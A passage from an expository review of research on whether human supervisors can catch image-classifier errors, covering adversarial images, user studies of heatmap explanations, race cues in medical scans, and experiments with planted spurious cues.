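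Some participants may instead have noticed the alterations. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that any visible traces were too slight to affect decisions, but they did not test this. A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a maximum change of 8 out of 255 as its example of a highly altered image, and Nguyen and colleagues' limit was twice that. As in Zhou and Firestone's guessing game, there is no false-alarm rate for the adversarial images, so a participant who rejected anything that looked grainy would have scored well on them.

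People can miss an error caused by an invisible alteration when the classifier confuses two similar dog breeds. One attack made the classifier label a collie as a Shetland sheepdog, a smaller breed with a similar coat and face. The heatmaps highlighted the dog's face, and the similar images showed dogs that most people could not tell from the one in the photograph, so both seemed to support the wrong label. The cause was as inhuman as in the bee eater case, but many people would have made the same mistake unaided.

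A supervisor's chance of catching an error depends on whether they can tell the object apart from the category the classifier named. Participants said they already knew the category in about 79% of the ImageNet trials but only 43% of the dog trials, and they were better at judging ImageNet labels.

In the ImageNet task, however, people were only about 0.5 to 6 percentage points more accurate on categories they said they knew, and on dogs there was no clear difference. The definition and sample photographs probably narrowed the gap by teaching people about unfamiliar categories. Knowing a category's name also doesn't ensure that people can recognize it, since many have heard of a Shetland sheepdog but can't distinguish it from a collie.

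### More agreement or better judgement

Half of the unaltered photographs had correct labels, so they allow a comparison of hit rates and false-alarm rates.

| Condition | ImageNet: wrong labels rejected | ImageNet: right labels rejected | ImageNet: all labels accepted | Dogs: wrong labels rejected | Dogs: right labels rejected | Dogs: all labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 61% | 14% | 62% | 42% | 25% | 67% |
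| Grad-CAM | 59% | 11% | 64% | 39% | 22% | 69% |
| Extremal perturbation | 60% | 13% | 63% | 32% | 21% | 73% |
| Salient object | 60% | 16% | 62% | 46% | 29% | 63% |
| Similar images | 63% | 11% | 64% | 33% | 20% | 73% |

On ImageNet, similar images helped people reject slightly more of the wrong labels and fewer of the right ones. The sensitivity score d′ rose from 1.34 when people saw only the classifier's confidence to 1.58 when they saw similar images.

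On dogs, similar images made people more willing to agree with the classifier. They accepted 73% of the labels although only half were correct, and d′ fell from 0.47 to 0.39. The salient-object group, whose heatmaps ignore the classifier, rejected the largest share of wrong dog labels. But it also rejected the largest share of correct ones, and its d′ of 0.46 was practically the same as with no heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that these heatmaps, which covered the whole dog or an irrelevant area, looked so poor that people distrusted the labels.

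Errors that the classifier made with high confidence were much harder to catch. On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score rejected 79% of the easy wrong labels but only 43% of the hard ones. With similar images, they rejected 89% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. On dogs, people rejected 26% of the hard wrong labels with only the confidence score and 19% with similar images. People may have trusted the high score, or the photographs may have been difficult for other reasons.

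Some of these misses were arguably not mistakes. The researchers judged the official label debatable for about 63% of the medium ImageNet photographs that the similar-images group wrongly accepted. One showed a prominent spider, which the classifier labeled a spider, but the official label was "spider web".

### When similar images mislead

Later experiments from the same laboratory cast doubt on whether similar images generally help people judge a classifier's labels. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested 709 people. On ImageNet, people who saw no explanation judged the labels correctly 81.6% of the time, while those who saw similar images did so 75.8% of the time. The two groups judged different classifiers' labels on different photographs, so the explanations may not have caused the difference.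 Even so, the result shows that the advantage found in 2021 is not dependable.

The same researchers also asked people to judge labels for 200 bird species. Participants rejected 41% of the wrong labels when they saw no explanation and 33% when they saw similar images. When boxes on the similar images marked the parts that the classifier had matched to the new photograph, such as a patch of wing, participants rejected 53%. They also accepted fewer correct labels, 86% instead of 90%.

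Showing people images that resemble the one being classified can mislead them, because those images all come from the category the classifier assigned. If it mistakes one seabird for another, people see the most similar examples of the wrong species and none of the right one. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead showed people one photograph from each of the five species the classifier ranked most likely. In a study with 60 people, the share of wrong labels rejected rose from 22% to 49%, while the share of right labels accepted fell from 91% to 80%. People became more suspicious overall, but they also got better at telling right labels from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 0.58 to 0.82.

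Showing people more typical examples may also help. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to judge labels for handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Half of the labels were wrong. One group saw the training images most similar to the numeral, and the other saw images more typical of the category the classifier had named. On a five-point scale of correctness, the second group rated wrong labels lower than the first did (2.49 versus 2.83) and rated right labels about the same. The mismatch is easier to see with a typical example of the wrong numeral than with an untypical one that resembles the numeral being judged.

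### If most labels are right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen estimated how accurate their participants would have been on the original collections, where most labels are right. They weighted the results for the unaltered photographs by how common each difficulty group was. They compared these estimates with an automatic rule that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is above a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people with only the confidence score 84.8%, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8%.

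Heatmaps look more useful in this estimate than in the experiment, but much of the gain came from people accepting correct labels. When the classifier was correct and confident, people with heatmaps accepted its label 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 92% for people without them.

The estimate for dogs shows more clearly how overall accuracy can hide missed errors. People shown similar images were the only group to beat the automatic rule, with 82.9% accuracy against 81.1%, but they had caught only a third of the wrong labels on unaltered photographs. They did well because 71% of the dog photographs in the collection had correct labels given with high confidence, and they accepted 97% of those. The rarer errors are, the higher the overall accuracy of someone who accepts every label. If one label in a hundred is wrong, that person is right 99% of the time without catching any errors.

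The hit rates might also be lower where errors are rare. These participants saw a wrong label in two out of three questions, so they had good reason to keep looking for errors. They also had to answer every question before moving on, so the results apply more directly to people in the loop than to people on the loop.

ResNet-34 is an old network, and a current one would make fewer and different errors. Engineers can also train networks to resist attacks, but this does not make them classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared 17 attack-resistant classifiers with people on images designed to make other models disagree. The classifiers chose the same label as a participant 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Some labels from such classifiers would still look wrong to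 people, though the classifier would not be mistaken in every case.

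## Why experiments on heatmaps disagree

Nguyen and colleagues found that heatmaps made little difference to how well people judged a classifier's labels. Other researchers have found large benefits, and some have found harm. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers gave people different tasks.

### People expect the machine to be right

The best evidence for heatmaps comes from Folke and colleagues' *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They chose three images for each of 30 kinds of object. ResNet-50 had labelled one photograph correctly and mislabelled the other two images, an ordinary photograph and a natural adversarial image. They later dropped one image, leaving 89.

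Participants saw each photograph with two labels, one of them correct, and predicted which one the network had given. If the network had erred, the other label was its wrong answer. If it had been correct, the other label was the category it most often confused with the correct one.

The 160 participants formed four equal groups. One saw no explanation, one saw heatmaps, one saw four example photographs (two from each category on offer), and one saw both. The heatmaps marked the pixels that had pushed the network towards the label it actually gave. The paper reports its results as log-odds, which convert to these shares of correct predictions:

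| Explanation | Network right | Network wrong, ordinary photograph | Network wrong, natural adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 27% | 26% |
| Heatmaps | 95% | 44% | 49% |
| Examples | 88% | 32% | 35% |
| Both | 88% | 39% | 47% |

Without an explanation, people predicted only about a quarter of the network's errors, whereas guessing would have predicted half. They evidently expected the network to label images as they would, and Folke and colleagues propose that people assume this of a classifier until something shows them otherwise. For example, the network labelled one adversarial image of an accordion "breastplate". A person will predict "accordion", but may reconsider if the heatmap marks something other than the instrument.

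People shown heatmaps predicted an error on 49% of the photographs that the network had mislabelled but on only about 5% of those it had labelled correctly, so they were not guessing. If a predicted error counts as a rejection of the label, the sensitivity score d′ rises from about 1.27 with no explanation to 1.58 with heatmaps. Examples alone lower it to about 0.82, because they made people more suspicious of both right and wrong labels.

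Even the small rise in false alarms would matter where errors are rare. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong and these rates still hold. Among 10,000 labels, people with heatmaps would foresee 23 more errors than people without them, but would wrongly suspect about 260 more correct labels.

Heatmaps helped slightly more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors. Folke and colleagues suggest that a classifier tends to rely on odd features when it mislabels adversarial images, and that a heatmap exposes those features. The extra benefit may not be dependable, because Yang, Folke and Shafto saw no clear distinction between the two kinds of mistake in their pilot work for *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), which used the same kind of task. They therefore analysed both kinds together, and again found that heatmaps helped people stop assuming that the network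 would classify images as they did.

### When people already know that the machine is wrong

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found the opposite effect. They showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's wrong label from five options. The other four options were chosen at random from the remaining ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made by three methods.

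In their first experiment, workers picked the wrong label 81% of the time without heatmaps and 73% with them. The two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. The second experiment corrected this by using the same 200 photographs with separate groups of workers, and heatmaps again lowered accuracy, from 73% to 63%. Shen and Huang also sorted the photographs by the likely reason for the error:

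| Likely reason for the error | Photographs | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two categories look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on the setting | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The network named another object in the picture | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The network relied on one part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The official label was wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The second is surprising, because a heatmap should be most useful when a network has relied on the setting, as when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" though the picture contained no curtain. But that result comes from only 18 photographs.

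The two experiments may disagree because participants had to work out different things. In Folke and colleagues' experiment, people only had to doubt the network, because once they did, the one remaining label was the right answer. Shen and Huang's workers knew from the start that the network was wrong, so a heatmap could not help by raising doubt. They had to work out what the network had mistaken the object for. When the alternatives were random, they could do this well by choosing the label that most resembled the picture, much as people did in Zhou and Firestone's guessing game. The heatmaps may have distracted them from that resemblance.

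Shen and Huang also suggest that the heatmaps may have represented the network poorly, especially where it had failed, or that heatmaps may be the wrong format for explaining errors. Because the workers saw all five heatmaps at once, the experiment cannot show whether one method caused most of the harm.

### Judging from the heatmap alone

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed the label names to test how much a heatmap reveals by itself. Participants saw a photograph and a heatmap for the network's unnamed answer, then said whether they thought the answer was correct. Each version of the study had 50 participants.

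With Grad-CAM heatmaps of birds, people accepted 72.4% of the model's right answers and 67.2% of its wrong ones. With ImageNet photographs, they accepted 70.8% of the right answers and 55.2% of the wrong ones. The d′ was about 0.15 for birds and 0.42 for ImageNet, so the heatmaps gave people little basis for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues interpret the high acceptance of wrong answers as confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations make people trust a machine even when it errs. Their experiment cannot establish this because it had no group without heatmaps. Participants may instead have leaned towards "correct" whenever they were unsure. Kim and colleagues left that group out because people with neither a label nor a heatmap would have had nothing to judge.

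In a second task, people saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different unnamed label, and tried to choose the one for the correct label. For photographs of birds, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network had identified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not. Guessing would have given 25%.

Participants valued the explanations anyway. On average, they said they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones.

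### Tasks about the machine and tasks about the image

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps from 52 publications. Of these studies, 47 compared people who had heatmaps with people who had no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 55% of the 47, no effect in 70% and some negative effect in 30%; some studies had more than one of these results.

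These figures add up to more than 100% because some studies reported more than one outcome. Folke and colleagues, for example, found a benefit when the network was wrong and a harm when it was right. In all, the 47 studies reported 73 outcomes: 26 benefits, 33 null effects and 14 harms.

The percentages also don't measure how much heatmaps help. A study that found a large overall benefit and a small harm in one condition counts once under each heading, and a study with many conditions has more chances to appear under every heading. Müller also included studies regardless of their quality, and only about half of the 68 reported statistical analyses of how people performed. Some of the null effects may therefore come from experiments too small to detect a difference.

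The kind of task explained more of the disagreement. In just over half of the studies, people judged the machine, for instance by predicting its output or finding a fault in it. In about 40%, they judged the image, for instance by naming a species of bird. The rest included both kinds of task.

When the task was about the machine, heatmaps usually helped if the machine was wrong. People who assume that a classifier sees as they do already predict its correct answers, so a heatmap can improve only their predictions of its errors. This account fits an earlier experiment by Yang and colleagues, cited by Müller, in which heatmaps were most useful when the network had mislabelled a familiar object. People had found these objects easy and expected the network to find them easy too. Heatmaps did not help when the network had correctly labelled something unfamiliar.

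When the task was about the image, heatmaps rarely helped, and when they did, it was mainly because the machine was right. A correct heatmap can direct people to a detail they would have overlooked, while a misleading one can direct them to the wrong place. Even a correct heatmap doesn't help people who already know where to look. In one study that Müller describes, heatmaps did not help participants estimate people's ages from photographs more accurately. Participants could already see the wrinkles but could not tell how many years they represented.

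Evidence about images is thinner than evidence about machines. Part of it comes from an experiment in which people learned to predict how a network would classify leaves, which Müller elsewhere counts as a task about the machine. Müller also acknowledges that the boundary between the two categories is blurred. Asking whether a word matches a picture has the same structure as asking whether a machine's label is acceptable, but the review puts the first under images and the second under machines.

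### The right place, wrongly read

The leaf experiment was one of three in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). Each experiment had about 240 participants, who learned to predict which of two labels a network would give. In each of three rounds, they studied five pictures with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some groups saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw any during the tests.

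One network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, because the researchers had trained it on a biased set of pictures. Another distinguished two families of leaves that differ in details such as their veins and edges. The third, ResNet-50, often confused kit foxes and red foxes. For the dogs and the foxes, half of the pictures had wrong labels, so people could not succeed just by knowing the animals.

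The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last test. SmoothGrad averages the pixel-by-pixel heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of a picture. The unrelated heatmaps marked eye-catching areas and did not depend on the network.

| Heatmaps during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
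| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |

Grad-CAM helped people a great deal with the huskies and wolves. Once they saw the heatmaps mark the snow or grass instead of the animal, they could predict the network's answer from the background of a new picture. For the foxes, none of the six heatmap methods tested was significantly better than no heatmap.

Colin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected a network's answer but not what the network responded to in those parts. Suppose the network labels a kit fox "red fox" with a score of 8. Covering the head lowers the score to 3, while covering the ground leaves it at 8, so the heatmap shows a bright head on dark ground. If the network had correctly answered "kit fox", covering the head might have lowered that score by just as much and produced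 the same heatmap. A person who sees the heatmap learns that the head mattered but not what the network responded to there, as with a heatmap that highlights the school bus.

A heatmap can expose an error caused by the network relying on the wrong region of an image. If the network relied on the right region but still misclassified the image, the heatmap looks normal and may even reassure the supervisor.

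To test this explanation, the researchers compared the regions that the heatmaps marked for each pair of categories, using a computer measure of how alike two pieces of a picture look to people. The more alike the regions, the less the heatmaps helped, and the fox regions were very alike whichever method produced the heatmap. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the three experiments also used different networks and subjects. A poor match between the heatmaps and the networks' behaviour does not seem to be responsible, because the fox heatmaps scored no worse than the others on a standard measure of that match.

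Some newer methods are meant to supply the missing information, for example by showing other pictures in which the network responded to the same feature. In every study of these methods that Müller found, combining heatmaps with the added information helped people more than heatmaps alone. Müller cautions that researchers often design such comparisons to show a new method at its best.

### What has no place to mark

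Some causes of error have no particular location. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 people with a technical background predicted whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar ones and the network's answers for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12, but not of the photograph they were judging.

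Heatmaps raised participants' accuracy in predicting the network's answers from 55.1% to 60.7%. The network was wrong about 8 of the 14 photographs, so predicting an error every time would have scored 57.1%. Most participants instead tended to expect the network to be right, and did so in 67.3% of cases. Even with heatmaps, they correctly predicted its answer in only 43.8% of cases where it missed an animal and 49.2% of cases where it reported one that wasn't there.

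One difficulty is that heatmaps show little when a network misses something. If the network found almost no evidence of a horse, the heatmap for "horse" is almost blank, and the viewer cannot tell what was missing. Causes such as poor contrast or dim lighting affect the whole picture, so no single region stands out.

Heatmaps also changed what people thought about. Participants listed the features they believed the network used, and Alqaraawi and colleagues counted how many belonged to a specific part of the picture, such as ears or legs. These made up 83.9% of the features listed by people who had seen heatmaps and 54.6% of those listed by the others, who mentioned colour and background more often. A supervisor who has learned from heatmaps might similarly overlook the lighting when it is the real cause of an error.

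### When the output is enough

A heatmap is also redundant if people already look where the machine finds its evidence. In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied a detector that draws boxes around the vehicles in road scenes. First, 68 people clicked on every vehicle they thought the detector would find and everything else they thought it would mistake for a vehicle. They then studied scenes in which coloured boxes marked what the detector had found, what it had missed and what it had reported by mistake. Half the participants could also switch to a heatmap. Afterwards, everyone made predictions for new scenes.

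Both groups became better at predicting the detector's mistaken reports and at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output. The group with heatmaps improved no more than the other. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because people were already looking at the areas that affected the detector's output. When Qi and colleagues blotted out the areas people had looked at, the detector's confidence fell about as much as when they blotted out the areas its heatmaps marked.

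Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would find. Participants stopped assuming that the detector performed as they did, but their new estimates of its performance were no more accurate. The experiment had no group that practised without seeing the detector's output, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Later work has compared different kinds of heatmap. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed graduates in information and communication technology three photographs from each of 12 ImageNet categories, with heatmaps. For each category, participants estimated how often ResNet-50 was right and predicted which of six further photographs it would label correctly.

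People with Grad-CAM did best, but their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by 18 percentage points on average, and they misjudged 37% of the photographs. People with LIME, a method that hides sections of a picture and records how the output changes, misjudged 40%. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the heatmaps or how satisfied they were with them. Satisfaction averaged about 4 out of 5, so it was a poor guide to how much a heatmap helped. Kares and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so their results compare the methods with each other but don't show whether any of them is better than no heatmap.

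### The supervisor's version of the task

A supervisor usually sees the machine's label, perhaps with the picture and a heatmap, and has to accept or reject the label. Few of these experiments reproduce that situation. Folke and colleagues asked participants to infer the network's answer from a heatmap computed for that answer. In practice, anyone who has the heatmap could also have the label, and seeing "breastplate" beside a picture of an accordion makes the error more obvious than any heatmap does. Shen and Huang's workers knew that every label was wrong, whereas a supervisor has to find out whether a label is wrong. Kim and colleagues withheld the label.

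The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest match. People saw a photograph with a label and judged the label. A supervisor who cannot tell a kit fox from a red fox would struggle with that task, and a heatmap that marks the animal's head does not explain how the two species differ.

Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped greatly with huskies and wolves, but their participants no longer had heatmaps when they made their predictions. The benefit therefore applies to an earlier stage of the work, when someone studies a classifier's past answers to learn where it is likely to fail. An organization could use heatmaps in the same way to train supervisors before they start. Supervisors who had learned that a classifier relies on snow could then pick out the risky pictures by eye, if they could see the pictures.

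## Medical images with cues that people cannot see

People can learn to distrust a classifier on snowy pictures because they can see snow. But some medical imaging networks respond to patterns that nobody has managed to see, even researchers who knew the patterns were there and looked for them. The best-studied example concerns a patient's race.

### Reading race from an X-ray

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict a patient's race from an X-ray or other scan alone. They used patients' self-reported race as the correct answer. The study covered only Asian, Black and White patients, because other groups were too small or hospitals had recorded them inconsistently.

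The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that a network gives a higher "Black" score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network has an AUC of 1. On chest X-rays from collections the networks had not trained on, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98. It was 0.87 to 0.90 on chest CT scans from other collections, and 0.81 on mammograms.

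Radiologists do not expect an X-ray to reveal race, so the researchers tested whether other patient characteristics could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Disease may play some part, since the AUC fell to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on patients with an equal distribution of diseases.

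The researchers then degraded the images. One filter removed everything except fine texture. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the filtered images were X-rays, but networks trained on those images still identified race well. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and they did better than chance even on images of 4 by 4 pixels. Heatmaps did not locate the cue either, because they marked no region consistently. When the researchers covered the regions that the heatmaps did mark, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or higher.

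Evidence about what people can do is weaker. Gichoya and colleagues did not report testing radiologists on the task, and relied on what they call a "widely held, but tacit, belief among radiologists" that it is almost impossible. An earlier version, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues' *Reading Race* (2021), stated that networks can identify race where clinical experts cannot. The published summary qualifies this claim with "often". Nobody could plausibly identify race from an image that no longer looks like an X-ray, but how well radiologists would do with ordinary X-rays remains an open question.

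Later results suggest that the cue varies with the kind of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but could not predict race as accurately. It explains that networks infer race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ between the groups. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Clinicians read these measurements every day, so people can miss a cue even when they can see all the numbers that contain it.

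### Whether a radiologist could tell

Banerjee and colleagues warned that a model could secretly use race to misdiagnose every Black patient, and that radiologists looking at the same images "would not be able to tell". In a statement published by Emory University (2022), Gichoya also warned that radiologists would be unable to tell if a model that relied on race made race-specific errors.

This is true of the cause of the errors, but not necessarily of the errors themselves. Suppose a program uses race to decide that a patient with a collapsed lung is healthy. A radiologist who reads the X-ray independently can still see the collapsed lung, and the patient's symptoms, blood tests or later scans may also contradict the program. In the extreme case that the warning describes, the radiologist would recognize and reject one wrong output after another but could not diagnose the errors, because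 he or she would not know what the rejected cases had in common.

A radiologist would also miss the mistake if the disease were hard to see, or if they followed the program's advice, as clinicians sometimes do even when that advice is biased. Nobody would notice it if a hospital let the program clear X-rays that no one else read. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021) is about this kind of mistake, in which a program reports that a sick patient is healthy. According to Gichoya and colleagues, it showed that such programs would miss disease in more Black and female patients than White and male ones.

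A racial difference in a program's error rate shows up only in statistics covering many patients. Suppose a program misses a disease in 10% of sick White patients and 20% of sick Black patients. A radiologist who checks its answers for 20 sick patients from each group should expect two misses among the White patients and four among the Black patients. But about one such radiologist in four would, by chance, find at least as many misses among the White patients as among the Black patients. With 400 patients in each group, the expected numbers are 40 and 80, and the radiologist would almost always find more misses among the Black patients.

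In *Is radiology AI technology racist?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, Gichoya's co-author Lauren Oakden-Rayner says that people cannot recognize when a program is using race unless they collect demographic information, which radiologists rarely have to hand. Gichoya and colleagues therefore recommend audits that compare a program's performance by race, sex and age. Such an audit can show that a program performs worse for one group even if nobody has found the cue.

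The study did not show that race recognition causes misdiagnosis. In the 2021 version, the researchers took a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new last layer to report race, keeping the network's other weights fixed. This reached an AUC of 0.86, so the network's internal numbers contained information about race, but that information could have had little effect on its diagnoses. The published article acknowledges that it established no new disparities, yet concludes that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes. It bases that conclusion on the networks' ability to recognize race and on disparities found in earlier studies, but something else could explain both.

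### Planting a fault

Researchers seldom know for certain what an existing network relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, avoided this problem by building the faults themselves. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they showed it skies and forests without animals, it labeled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background. Heatmaps from a wide range of methods marked the background, so they exposed the fault in this case.

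In a separate experiment, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs with a network's labels and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network for sale. With heatmaps from three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound network, and 2, 2 and 3 for a network that relied on the background. Most participants noticed that the faulty network's heatmaps marked something unexpected, but some recommended it anyway.

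Participants rejected two other faulty networks more firmly. One had been trained on mislabelled pictures and received median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. In the other, the researchers had reset some of the trained weights to random values. In both cases, participants relied mainly on the labels, which they could see were wrong, and paid little attention to the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may not hold for subjects that people know less well than dogs.

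The heatmaps would have been a poor guide to these faults anyway. Pictures the network had learned with the wrong label produced heatmaps much like those from a network that had learned the right one. The test of resetting the weights came from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues. If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, erasing part of that learning should change the heatmap. With several methods, the heatmap barely changed after the researchers randomized the network's later layers. A supervisor using one of these methods could see a sensible outline of the dog even if the network could no longer recognize dogs.

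### Suspected and unsuspected cues

Someone who suspects that a network relies on a hospital's tag can look for X-rays with that tag and check whether the heatmap marks it, but without that suspicion they may never look at the right X-rays or may overlook the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined this difference with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs.

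The researchers added a spurious cue to every training image in one category. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The hand X-rays, for example, were divided into five age groups, and the cue marked the children who had not reached puberty. To check that a network had learned the cue, the researchers added it to images from other categories. They counted the network as faulty if this switched more than 85% of its answers to the marked category, and as sound if each of the three cues switched fewer than 10%.

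They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the cue, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat scores above 0.75 as high similarity and scores from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. The table gives the range of scores across four heatmap methods.

| Cue in the image | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, and the network relies on it | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
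| Tag, but the network ignores it | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Blur, and the network relies on it | 0.13–0.21 | 0.13–0.31 | 0.29–0.35 |

The heatmaps usually marked the tag when a network relied on it, but they marked it nearly as strongly when the network ignored it. For dogs, one method scored higher for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

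The heatmaps did much worse with blur, which Adebayo and colleagues class as a non-visible cue. An appendix table lists far higher blur scores, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even a heatmap that marked the blurred area correctly would not show which feature of that area affected the classification, as with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' experiments.

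The researchers compared the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks on images without the cue, to imitate a user with no suspicions. They concluded that the heatmaps did not reliably reveal the fault. But for most methods, the two sets of heatmaps were only weakly similar on the researchers' own scale, so they did differ in some way. This difference is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how similar the heatmaps of two sound networks are. In practice, a supervisor would have only one network's heatmaps and nothing to compare them with.

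The paper also describes an experiment in which 200 people rated networks that identify dog breeds, again from 1 to 5. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. Besides heatmaps, they tested two kinds of explanation. One showed the training images that had most influenced an answer. The other, called TCAV, measures how strongly a category's score depends on a concept the user chooses, such as floppy ears or a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

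| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had received a warning and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. People who saw heatmaps rated it a point lower than the sound one, but their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, which does not amount to rejecting the network.

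TCAV worked because somebody had already chosen the right concept to test. Anyone who suspects a tag can do a simpler check, without needing an explanation, by pasting it onto other X-rays and seeing whether the labels change, but people who do not suspect the tag have no reason to try this. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts images into pieces and treats each piece as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

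A person may still become suspicious of a visible cue if they see it marked often enough. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that in many experiments, people see only images that contain the fault, which exaggerates how useful explanations would be in practice. If one X-ray in 50 carries the tag, a person who inspects 20 at random has about a 67% chance of seeing no tags.

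*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for cues that nobody suspected. It proposes a way to score explanations, but a person looking at them could still miss a difference large enough to affect the score. All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the fault, but people can also manipulate explanations to make them look normal.

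### Heatmaps that miss the disease

Supervisors might use heatmaps more simply, to check whether the network relied on the diseased part of the image. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested how well seven heatmap methods locate ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the correct answer. A separate group of radiologists then did the same to provide a human benchmark for the heatmaps.

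Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the correct outline was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average and 76.2% lower for lung lesions. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For two findings, Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists'.

The comparison included only images in which the network had correctly reported the finding, so the misplaced heatmaps accompanied correct answers. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well (AUC 0.969), but the brightest point of the heatmap fell on the device only 36% of the time. A supervisor who rejected the output whenever the brightest point was elsewhere would have rejected most of these correct detections.

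Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the networks or the heatmaps were at fault. A network might detect a tube from a spurious cue, something else in the X-ray that tends to accompany tubes, or it might use the tube itself while the heatmap misrepresents this. A supervisor could not tell which had happened.

### Altered mammograms

An attacker could alter a medical image to mislead a classifier. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, distinguish invisible alterations from ones that change what a doctor would see. They expect a radiologist who reads the image to easily catch the errors that invisible alterations cause, just as anyone would reject the label "ostrich" for the school bus.

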